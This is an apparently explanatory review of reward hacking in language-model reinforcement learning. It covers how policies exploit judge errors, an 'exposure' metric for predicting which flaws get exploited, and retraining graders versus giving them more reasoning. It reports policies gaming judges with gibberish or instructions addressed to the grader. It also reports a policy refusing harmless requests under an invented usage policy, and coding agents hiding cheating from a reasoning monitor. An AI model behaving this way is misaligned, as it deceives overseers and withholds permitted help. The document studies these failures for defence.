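# Retraining AI graders during training versus giving them more time to think

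## How training against a grader exposes its mistakes

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers adjust a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks, a short program can score answers by comparing a final number with a stored solution or by running code against tests. No such program exists for scoring how helpful an explanation is or how good a short story is, so developers use a second model to score those answers.

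The model being trained is called the *policy*, and the model whose scores serve as its reward is called the *grader*. A grader may be a reward model, which outputs a number and which developers usually train on pairs of answers with the better one labeled. It may also be an LLM judge, a general-purpose large language model that reads the question and the answer and writes a verdict, sometimes after written reasoning. Both kinds of grader only approximate what the developers want, and both make mistakes.

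### The training loop

Many recent experiments run the loop with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) summarises as comparing each answer with others to the same prompt instead of assessing it in isolation. The policy writes a group of answers, often eight, and the grader scores them all. Each answer $i$ with score $r_i$ then receives an *advantage*:

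$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Then the policy writes new answers and the loop repeats.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a grading mistake on a school arithmetic problem. The task was to find how many pictures Randy, Peter and Quincy drew altogether, given that Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The correct answer is 5 + 8 + 28 = 41. The policy set out every step correctly but gave the last sum as 31, and the judge, a model several times larger than the policy, accepted it.

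Suppose a policy writes eight answers to this problem. Two reach 41, one is the fluent 31, and five are wrong in more obvious ways. The grader gives 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest, and it accepts the two correct answers and the 31. Those three each get an advantage of +1.21, and the other five each get −0.72. If the grader had rejected the 31, the two correct answers would each have got +1.62 and the six wrong ones −0.54. The mistake therefore pushes the policy towards the 31 instead of away from it, and weakens the push towards the correct answers.

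How strongly training reinforces an accepted answer depends on how many other answers in its group the grader accepts. If the grader accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) work out in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. If a problem is so hard that the only accepted answer is a bad one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.47. When all eight answers receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, a weakness of the method that *RePO* (2025) also notes.

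The *false-positive rate* is the share of bad outputs that the grader accepts as good, which is one in six in the example. *Reward hacking* means raising the grader's score without doing the task better. Despite the name, it doesn't require intent. The policy only has to sometimes happen to produce an answer the grader overrates, and the update then makes such answers more common. Training gives this many chances to happen. Each run in Lyu and colleagues' experiment involved 76,800 graded answers, from 300 steps of 32 prompts with eight answers each.

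One more quantity is needed, a measure of how far the policy has travelled. *KL divergence* takes the outputs that the trained policy now writes, compares the probability of each with its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithm of the ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the starting model is zero when the two behave identically and grows as the policy comes to favour outputs that the starting model would rarely have written. Developers sometimes subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy close to the starting model, though many GRPO implementations leave this penalty out.

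### Why accuracy on old data does not carry over

Developers normally test a grader on answers with known labels before they use it. A good result on this test is weaker evidence than it looks, for at least three reasons.

The best-known reason that training exposes a grader's mistakes is that the policy changes during training. A reward model learns from answers that the starting policy, or other models, wrote before that training began. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that optimisation then drives the policy towards outputs unlike those in the grader's training data, which the grader still has to score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit.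 That rule fails once the policy writes answers far longer than any in the data.

A second mechanism works even on familiar answers and with a grader that has no systematic bias. Let the grader's score be the true quality $X$ plus independent random noise $Z$. Picking the highest scores picks out answers of high quality, but also answers with lucky noise. Under simple assumptions about the noise, Gao and colleagues show that only a fraction

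$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

of an answer's apparent superiority is real. With as much noise as signal, an answer that scores two points above average is on average worth one. This makes progress slower than the scores suggest, but it cannot by itself make the policy worse, since true quality still rises whenever the score does. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, and they attribute most of the fall to the policy leaving the grader's training distribution.

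Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a grader can have a large error even close to the policy's starting point, and that training can exploit it by making the policy produce some of its existing outputs more often. Wang's experiments look like a case of this. With a three-billion-parameter judge as the only source of reward, the share of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's answers to held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90% over 150 steps, while the share that was actually correct went from 61% to 59%. When Wang rewarded the same policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so the policy could have improved with a better reward.

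The direction of a grader's errors also matters. Rejecting a correct answer does harm by steering the policy away from something good, but the policy can converge on a wrong answer that the grader accepts. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small language models as judges and found that about 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes were acceptances of wrong answers.

A grader's overall accuracy can mislead because it depends on which answers the policy produces. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers follow some faulty pattern, and the grader accepts that pattern 60% of the time but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is 0.6%. If training raises the pattern to half of all answers, the error rate rises to 30%, even though the grader hasn't changed. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the rate at which the policy produces a pattern by the rate at which the grader accepts it, and call the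 product *exposure*.

### Measuring the damage with a gold grader

To observe reward hacking, an experimenter needs a separate judge of the policy's answers that plays no part in training. Collecting enough human judgements to track a whole training run is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a substitute that most later experiments have adopted. They took a large reward model, with six billion parameters, as the *gold grader* and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, from three million to three billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs, then optimised policies against the smaller models while the gold grader separately scored the results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold grader is much larger in order to imitate the way human preferences are too complex for a reward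 model to capture fully.

The small grader's score kept climbing while the gold score climbed, levelled off and fell. *Overoptimisation* is the stretch of training after that peak. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, separates it from overfitting, where a model learns its training data too narrowly. In overoptimisation the trouble is too much reliance on an outside signal. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with

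$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which it decays. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger graders had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could travel further before its gains reversed. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance; it acted much like stopping the run early.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold grader in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and studied how the gain depends on the amount of labelled data. The best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer permits. Taken at face value, this means that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 40% when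 data is the limiting factor. But their theory assumes that the pairs to be labelled are fixed without knowledge of how good the answers are, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. A developer who labels what the policy currently writes is collecting adaptively, so this limit may not apply.

Quality does not always rise before it falls. In most of Wang's runs, accuracy stayed flat or fell from the start while acceptance went up. A definition that requires quality to rise and then drop would miss these runs.

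The more serious problem is that the gold grader can itself be fooled. Gao and colleagues warned that theirs stands in for human labels rather than for what people really want, and that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a far more capable model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold grader. One of their policies learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them and append a note praising the refusal, and the gold grader gave these outputs high marks. The rising gold score was a symptom of reward hacking, but Gao and colleagues' design would have counted it as proof of success. Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the gold model with a rule that compares the final answer with the reference solution. The rule agreed with a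 hand audit on 195 of 200 responses, but it limits the experiment to problems with checkable answers.

### Two ways to respond

If a developer finds that the policy has begun to exploit the grader, they can *refresh* the grader. They sample outputs from the current policy, obtain trustworthy labels for them, retrain the grader on those labels (usually together with the older ones), and continue training the policy against the new version. They can do this between rounds of policy training or continuously during it. Refreshing changes the grader's weights, and the new information comes from the labels.

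The other response is to leave the grader's weights unchanged and increase *grader inference compute*, the computation the grader uses for one verdict. The grader might write a longer chain of reasoning before its score, produce several independent verdicts for the developer to average, or carry out an extra checking step. For the answer of 31, refreshing would mean labelling that answer and others like it as wrong and training the grader on them. With more inference compute, the grader would instead add up 5, 8 and 28 before deciding.

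Experiments do not always separate the effect of changing a judge's weights from the effect of giving it more time to think. Liu and colleagues compared judges that averaged 43, 200, and 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict (a token is a word or part of a word), but they trained a separate judge for each level, so the weights differed along with the thinking time.

Using a larger grader and revising the grader's instructions are easy to confuse with retraining it or giving it more time to think. A larger grader has more knowledge available and uses more computation for every verdict, and it does help. In Wang's runs with a half-billion-parameter policy, a judge of 1.5 billion parameters was accepting 99% of wrong answers late in training, while a seven-billion-parameter judge from the same model family was accepting 47%. Revising the grader's instructions doesn't change its weights or much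 affect how much computation it uses. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold grader's prompt several times to target the fake-refusal trick, but the grader still failed to detect it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes another option, similar to refreshing, in which penalties for newly discovered bad habits accumulate on top of the reward model during training.

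### A fixed target and a moving one

Retraining changes the grader while the policy adapts to it, whereas a grader that only gets more time to think stays fixed. The policy then has the whole training run to find any error that the extra reasoning doesn't correct.

When a grader is retrained during training, the policy and the grader each change in response to the other, which is usually called *co-adaptation*. Wahi separates this from adaptation to an unchanged grader, and warns against assuming that a defence against one will control the other. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model together, and reports better results than with a static reward model. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cautions that a repaired grader is a new environment for the policy to learn, and that the two can settle on shared blind spots. In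 its clearest example, a monitor checked the written reasoning of coding agents for signs of cheating. Once training began to reward passing the monitor, the agents learned to keep their intentions out of the written reasoning and went on cheating.

A fair comparison therefore has to measure how much each approach lowers exploitation, how long the reduction lasts, and what resources it requires. Duration matters because a flaw that is invisible after 300 steps, the length of Lyu and colleagues' runs, may dominate by step 1,200, where Liu and colleagues stopped. Refreshing the grader requires new labels and retraining, while longer reasoning adds computation to every verdict. No published experiment appears to compare the two with equal resources, so the comparison has to draw on studies that test them separately, with different policies, tasks and gold graders.

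## Finding which grader errors a policy will exploit

Before choosing a repair, a developer whose grader has known flaws needs to find out which ones a policy will exploit, and cannot tell this from the grader's accuracy or a list of its flaws. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on mathematics with two small judges that compared each answer with a reference solution. One was an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The other was the same model after further training on labelled verdicts, which raised the share of correct answers it recognised in a difficult test set from 49% to 62% and made its acceptances more reliable. The second judge was more accurate but worked less well as a reward. After about 450 steps, the policy trained with it had learned to submit single symbols or long runs of gibberish, which the judge accepted,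 and training eventually collapsed. The policy trained with the original judge never exploited it in this way.

Probing the two judges for flaws would not have predicted the difference either. The further-trained judge accepted lone symbols more often than the original (30% of probes against 24%) but accepted gibberish less often (11% against 21%). *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in creative writing, where the judges that were more accurate on stored pairs of stories usually trained the weaker policies.

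### Exposure

To rank a grader's flaws before training, Lyu and colleagues use exposure. Its first factor is the pattern's *propensity* $p$, the share of the starting policy's answers that follow it, and its second is the grader's false-positive rate on that pattern. Multiplying both by $N$, the number of answers the policy writes per training step, gives exposure as an expected count of rewarded answers per step:

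$$E = N \times p \times \mathrm{FPR}.$$

In their runs, $N$ was 256. They predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure. If a pattern takes over after a roughly fixed number of rewards, the one that is rewarded most often should take over first.

A developer can measure both factors before training. To measure the false-positive rate, Lyu and colleagues submitted one fixed example of each pattern to the judge on 471 problems. They kept the wording fixed because a judge's acceptance rate for one wording could differ by as much as 67 percentage points from its average over similar wordings. To measure propensity, they sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of what a full run generates.

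### The experiment with planted patterns

The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that almost never produced the patterns of interest by itself, with only 19 of its 174,760 answers to candidate problems following any of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues' list, which includes bare punctuation, random characters, unsupported claims that the answer is correct and instructions addressed to the grader. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with these patterns, each at a dose of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. Each pattern received all three doses across three versions of the policy. A pattern that a judge readily accepts was therefore rare in one version and common in another, which separates the effect of the policy's propensity to produce a pattern from the effect of the judge's acceptance of it.

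The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges accounted for 24 runs, with three seeds each on a hard and an easy set of problems. Three more judges, held out to test whether the findings transferred, added nine runs on hard problems, and the other three runs were controls that used a policy with nothing planted. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of these answers that followed the pattern, were wrong, and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks.

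The policy exploited grader errors in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take over had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither factor.

A second measure is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure reached 0.974, false-positive rate 0.937 and propensity 0.847. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, treated as a sign of safety, reached 0.379, which is worse than guessing. The comparison is slightly unfair to accuracy, because a judge has one accuracy figure for all 14 patterns and that figure cannot rank them. But accuracy also failed to rank the judges. Lyu and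 colleagues included Huang and colleagues' two judges, and on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three seeds and the less accurate one in only one.

Exposure's margin over false-positive rate is small on this second measure, partly because most patterns that a judge rarely accepts are safe under either score. A sharper test came from six extra runs, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The patterns were chosen so that exposure and one of its factors predicted different winners. The pattern with higher exposure won in all six runs. In four of them, the policy wrote the winning pattern about four to six times as often as the other, although the judge accepted the other more readily. In the remaining two, the less frequent pattern won because the judge accepted it three times as often.

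Exposure also roughly predicted when a pattern would take over. The fitted onset step was $e^{5.64} E^{-1.03}$, or about 280 divided by the exposure, so a pattern with four rewarded answers per step should take over near step 70. In the six extra runs, onset came earlier, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, solved five to seven times in eight, the policy did not exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. The judges accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns on both sets, so they were no more lenient on the hard one.

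The contrast between hard and easy problems arises because GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group. On average, training reinforces a pattern only if the grader accepts it more often than those other answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of all answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore earned an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem but only 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one. A pattern accepted 60% of the time would be reinforced on the hard problems but suppressed on the easy ones, where that rate is below average. The hard and easy sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

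For a developer, the practical consequence is to audit the grader on the problems the policy usually fails.

### Blocking one pattern at a time

Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer removes a single flaw from a grader, which is the closest the study comes to a minimal patch. For four of the runs on hard problems, they wrote a rule that rejected every answer following one chosen pattern and left the judge's other verdicts unchanged. They recorded their predictions, then repeated each run with the same judge, seed and starting policy.

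In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. The policy had previously settled on a different pattern, and it settled on that one again. A developer who had audited only the judge and patched its most obvious flaw would not have prevented the exploit.

In the other two runs, they blocked the winning pattern. This delayed the first exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, because the policy exploited the judge with a different pattern. The new winner had the second-highest exposure with one judge and the third-highest with the other. In the latter case, the pattern predicted to win had a 30% chance of acceptance, while the judge accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers overall, so each appearance earned almost no advantage and its frequency stayed flat. Exposure identified the winner in three of the four runs, and false-positive rate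 identified it in none.

The block rejected its target every time and affected nothing else. A retrained grader may still miss some cases of the target, and it may also learn to reject related patterns or start accepting new ones. The masked runs therefore show only that the narrowest possible repair delays exploitation briefly when another pattern has nearly as much exposure.

A pattern with low initial exposure can still take over later in training. In three of the four runs where the more frequent pattern took over first, the other planted pattern had replaced it by step 300, although its starting exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, the group's average acceptance rises to that pattern's own rate, and a rarer pattern that the judge accepts more often begins to receive the larger advantage. Exposure measured before training identifies the pattern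 that takes over first, but a developer would need to measure it again to find the one that replaces it.

### How far the result carries

The evidence comes from one small policy, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. In the main runs, the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The 12 runs with exploitation started from three versions of the policy, and only four runs tested masking. A more capable policy might find a flaw that nobody had listed.

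Work in other settings supports the idea that propensity matters. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a known bias by adding a fixed bonus whenever an answer contained, for example, self-praise or certain words. They ran eight combinations of bias and dataset with a four-billion-parameter policy. The bonus was always the same size, but exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 in six combinations and never began in the other two. They suspect the policy produced the required behaviour too rarely in those two.

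Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied grader errors that nobody had planted. The grader was a set of short programming tests, about three per task, that some wrong programs pass. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted those that passed these tests but failed a much larger set. This audit took little compute and closely predicted which tasks would later have wrong programs rewarded (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match in order). Yet the share of rewarded wrong programs did not grow over 400 steps, and the policy's final performance on new tasks was within a fraction of a point of that of a policy trained on the larger test set. The wrong programs were varied and looked like honest attempts, with no single trick for training to amplify. An audit can thus identify where a grader will reward mistakes without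 showing that the policy will learn to make more of them.

Exposure is also a poor guide when the training settings differ, so it is best used to rank patterns within one planned run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 coding runs with deliberate loopholes in the scoring. How often a policy used a loophole before training did not determine when the loophole came to dominate, and repeated runs with identical settings differed too. Sampling more answers per prompt made the loophole dominate sooner, as the formula would suggest, since it raises $N$. Putting easy problems before hard ones had the same effect, but the formula does not include problem order. Deng and colleagues attribute this effect to the hard problems being concentrated late in training, where correct answers are too scarce to compete with the loophole. That fits what Lyu and colleagues saw on their hard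 set.

### The grader's ability or the gap between grader and policy

Lyu and colleagues' method needs a list of patterns, but some exploitation doesn't follow patterns that a detector could recognise. Wang read 220 wrong answers that judges had accepted in the school arithmetic runs, and most were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. The first error was a faulty plan in 127 of them and a slip in calculation in 54. For errors like these, it is more useful to know how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones in general.

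Wang trained two policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against fixed judges, making 12 policy–judge pairs in all. The judges gave their verdict in a single token, without written reasoning. Wang measured each judge's ability before training as the probability that it scored a random correct answer from the policy above a random wrong one. The measure of damage was the *fooled fraction*,

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0},$$

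where $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts at the start. It is zero when the policy's wrong answers pass no more often than they did before training, and one when they all pass. With the smaller policy and a three-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of wrong answers went from 27% to 86%, a fooled fraction of about 0.8.

Judges that were better at separating right from wrong tended to end up being fooled less. The rank correlation between a judge's ability and its average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150 was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Size alone was not a reliable substitute for measuring ability. The larger judge did better within each model family, but the fooled fractions of three judges from different families, each with seven to eight billion parameters, levelled off at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

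In two comparisons, the judge's own ability predicted the pace of exploitation better than a rival explanation, the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's. Wang chose both comparisons before the decisive runs, as cases where the two explanations predicted opposite results. In one, the smaller policy faced the three-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy faced a seven-billion-parameter judge. The first pairing had the wider gap, so under the rival explanation it should have held out at least as long. The fooled fraction reached one half around step 26 in the first pairing and step 90 in the second. In the other comparison, it did so at step 19 with the weaker judge and step 37 with the stronger one.

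Both comparisons contradict the gap account, but they don't rule it out. Under the seven-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached a fooled fraction of one half well before the smaller one, as the gap account would predict from the narrower gap. At a threshold of 0.3 that difference almost disappeared, and under the three-billion-parameter judge the smaller policy was faster. Wang's statistical test could not separate the accounts with 12 pairs, because the gap is calculated from the judge's ability and there were only two policies. The runs also provide little evidence about a judge weaker than its policy, the situation in which hacking got worse in experiments with debate training.

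Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical questions, using a judge that checked each answer against written criteria. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three members of a stronger, hidden panel rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training for a seven-billion-parameter policy. Keeping the same judge but using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced nearly the same rise. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In this setting, the choice of judge affected the share of wrongly credited criteria far more than the size of the policy did.

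### Two patterns and two repairs

An invented example shows why exposure matters when choosing between retraining a grader and giving it more time to think. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step and the grader often wrongly accepts two patterns. Pattern A makes up 4% of the answers, and the grader accepts it 60% of the time. Pattern B makes up 1%, and the grader accepts it 90% of the time. The developer can either retrain the grader on examples of A, which would cut A's acceptance rate to 5% and leave B's unchanged, or let the grader reason for longer, which would divide both rates by four.

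| Grader | Rewarded answers per step, pattern A | Rewarded answers per step, pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| Retrained on A | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Longer reasoning | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The lowest exposure at which a pattern took over in Lyu and colleagues' main runs was 1.92. Retraining deals with A more thoroughly than longer reasoning does, but it leaves B above that level. By their timing formula, retraining would delay the first takeover from about step 43, by A, to about step 119, by B. Longer reasoning leaves both patterns below 1.92. It also lowers A's acceptance rate to 15%, below the roughly 20% of all answers that judges accepted on hard problems, so training would tend to suppress A.

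The outcome depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If longer reasoning divided the rates by three instead of four, A would stay at 2.0, just over the 1.92 threshold. If retraining on A also lowered the acceptance of B from 90% to 70%, B would fall to 1.8 and retraining would look as good as reasoning. For simplicity, the example assumes that retraining doesn't generalise at all, that extra reasoning helps equally with every flaw, and that propensity is fixed, although the policy changes throughout training. The 1.92 threshold was observed in one small policy over 300 steps and isn't meant as a safe limit, since the patterns that took over late in the two-pattern runs had started below it.

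These objections don't change the kind of measurement a developer needs. A narrow repair works well when one pattern has far more exposure than the rest. When several patterns have similar exposure, the developer needs a repair that lowers many acceptance rates together, through either broader retraining data or more reasoning. Measuring the candidate graders on the same list of patterns, before and after each repair, would replace the invented factors with real ones.

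### What to log during a run

The training reward does not show when a policy has started exploiting the grader's errors. In every run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, even when the panel's score had stopped improving midway. A developer therefore also needs a hidden gold check. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and had a stronger model grade the policy's answers. In the run that collapsed, the training reward surged while the hidden score fell. In a healthy run with a different judge, the two stayed within 0.004 of each other.

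The hidden check should cover new problems and use the policy's most likely answer as well as random samples. In 11 of Wang's 12 policy–judge pairs, accuracy on sampled training answers rose early in the run. In the four pairs Wang examined, most of this apparent learning came from the policy concentrating on answers it was already likely to give, and its most likely answers were no more accurate than before. Gold checks also make mistakes, so it is worth reading a sample of answers by hand. Wang read 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the automatic checker had marked wrong, and found that 17 were correct. Twelve of those came from one pair, enough to lower its measured plateau from 0.41 to 0.37.

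The developer can use the hidden check to calculate the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and track it from step zero. The overall acceptance rate is unsuitable because it also rises when the policy improves. For graders that use written criteria, the developer can instead track Mahmoud and colleagues' measure, the share of newly credited criteria that a panel rejects.

Two numbers summarise the resulting curve. The onset is the first step at which acceptance of wrong answers has risen by a chosen amount and stayed there for two consecutive measurements, and the plateau is the level at which it settles. A high onset threshold can miss exploitation. With the smaller policy and the seven-billion-parameter judge, the fooled fraction levelled off at 0.37, and three of Wang's four runs never reached a threshold of 0.5. Recording only that onset would have missed the exploitation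 in those three runs, although acceptance of wrong answers had roughly tripled. Onset steps from different studies are also not comparable, because Deng and colleagues wait until half of all answers use the loophole, while Lyu and colleagues wait for a rise of five percentage points.

When a panel is too expensive to run often, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no judge. They have the policy write answers with the grading criteria in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the criteria. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With weak judges, it stopped shrinking midway through training, and in all four main runs the signal's best point fell within 100 steps of the panel's. The signal can show when to stop training but not what has gone wrong. To find that out, the developer also needs to count how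 often each known pattern appears in the policy's answers and measure how often the grader currently accepts it. The developer can then see a second pattern rising before it displaces the first.

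## Retraining the grader on the policy's new outputs

A developer can retrain a grader without knowing its flaws in advance, because if the policy has come to rely on a flaw, many of its new answers will exploit it.

### The refresh loop

Wolf and colleagues give the procedure as an algorithm for reward models trained on pairs of answers. It starts with a policy $\pi_0$ already trained on example answers. Round $k$ then goes as follows.

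1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the latest policy, $\pi_{k-1}$.
2. Label the better answer in each pair.
3. Combine the new pairs with those from earlier rounds to form the training set $D_k$.
4. Train a new reward model $R_k$ on $D_k$ and, optionally, combine it with earlier reward models.
5. Choose where the policy restarts, for example from $\pi_0$ or from $\pi_{k-1}$.
6. Train the policy against the reward model to obtain $\pi_k$, then begin the next round.

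The first round is ordinary training against a fixed grader, so refreshing only begins with the second.

In step 4, the reward model's scores imply a probability that the answer labelled better, $y^+$, beats the other, $y^-$:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,\,y^+) - R(x,\,y^-))}}$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log P$ over all pairs in $D_k$. Each pair raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to $1 - P$. This factor is 0.73 when the reward model scores an exploit one point above a better answer, and 0.05 when it already orders a pair correctly by three points. Retraining therefore concentrates on the comparisons that the grader gets wrong, provided that the training set contains them.

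The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary and can shift from one round of retraining to the next. A jump in the training reward after the grader is retrained is therefore not evidence that the policy has improved.

An LLM judge needs a different step 4. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods. A teacher model writes sample verdicts with reasoning, and the developer sorts them by whether they match the known label. The judge then learns to imitate the correct verdicts, to prefer them to the incorrect ones, or both. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the judge directly on the labels.

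### Missing data at high scores

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made early and influential use of the loop in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had found that their reward models became less reliable at higher scores. In one test, they split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in policy training, but later the second model's scores were lower.

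Bai and colleagues blamed a lack of data. The first reward model learns from the outputs of an initial model, and few of those deserve a high score, as the review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also explains. About once a week, Bai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from their best trained policy, mixed these comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies.

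Some of Bai and colleagues' early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. These replies resulted from a gap in the training data. In the conversations meant to test harmlessness, crowdworkers had picked the *more harmful* of two answers, so the data contained a lot of detail about bad answers but little about what an excellent answer to a difficult request would look like. More comparisons of the same kind would not have filled this gap, and Bai and colleagues planned to ask for the best answer instead.

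One weakness of the loop is that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so a sample from the latest policy covers a narrow range. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by collecting answers from several snapshots of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

A refreshed grader also has a harder task than the old one, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. The final reward model, trained on all the data, agreed with 74% of human choices between answers from the early models but only 67% of choices between answers from the refreshed policies. Lower accuracy on new data therefore doesn't mean that a refresh has failed. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the refreshed policies to earlier ones, although their preferences still didn't match the reward models' predictions.

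### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers with a gold grader, which let them repeat the loop many times. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million (160 million in some runs) and the gold grader seven billion. In each round, the gold grader labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of everyday requests to an assistant. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. Every 300 steps, both graders scored its answers to 2,000 instructions outside the training data. Each setting ran for four rounds with eight random seeds, except one setting that had four seeds.

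When the reward model learned from all the data collected so far and the policy restarted from $\pi_0$ each time, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round. The policy also reached higher gold scores at a given KL divergence. The gains flattened after about three rounds in most settings, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setting.

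Average scores understate the remaining problem, because two graders can agree on average while disagreeing about the highest-scoring answers. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two graders' scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. Within each round, the mismatch shrank as the policy's answers became more like those the reward model had learned from, then grew as the policy moved beyond them. It grew fastest in the first round. A retrained grader is therefore most reliable on answers similar to the previous policy's final outputs.

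Wolf and colleagues compared retraining the grader on the newest 1,000 comparisons, on a mixture of 1,000 drawn from all rounds, and on everything collected so far. Using everything worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and the mixture did slightly better than the newest data alone. All three were far safer than training the grader for a single round. Their gold scores stayed positive even after the KL divergence passed about 200, where the single-round score fell below zero.

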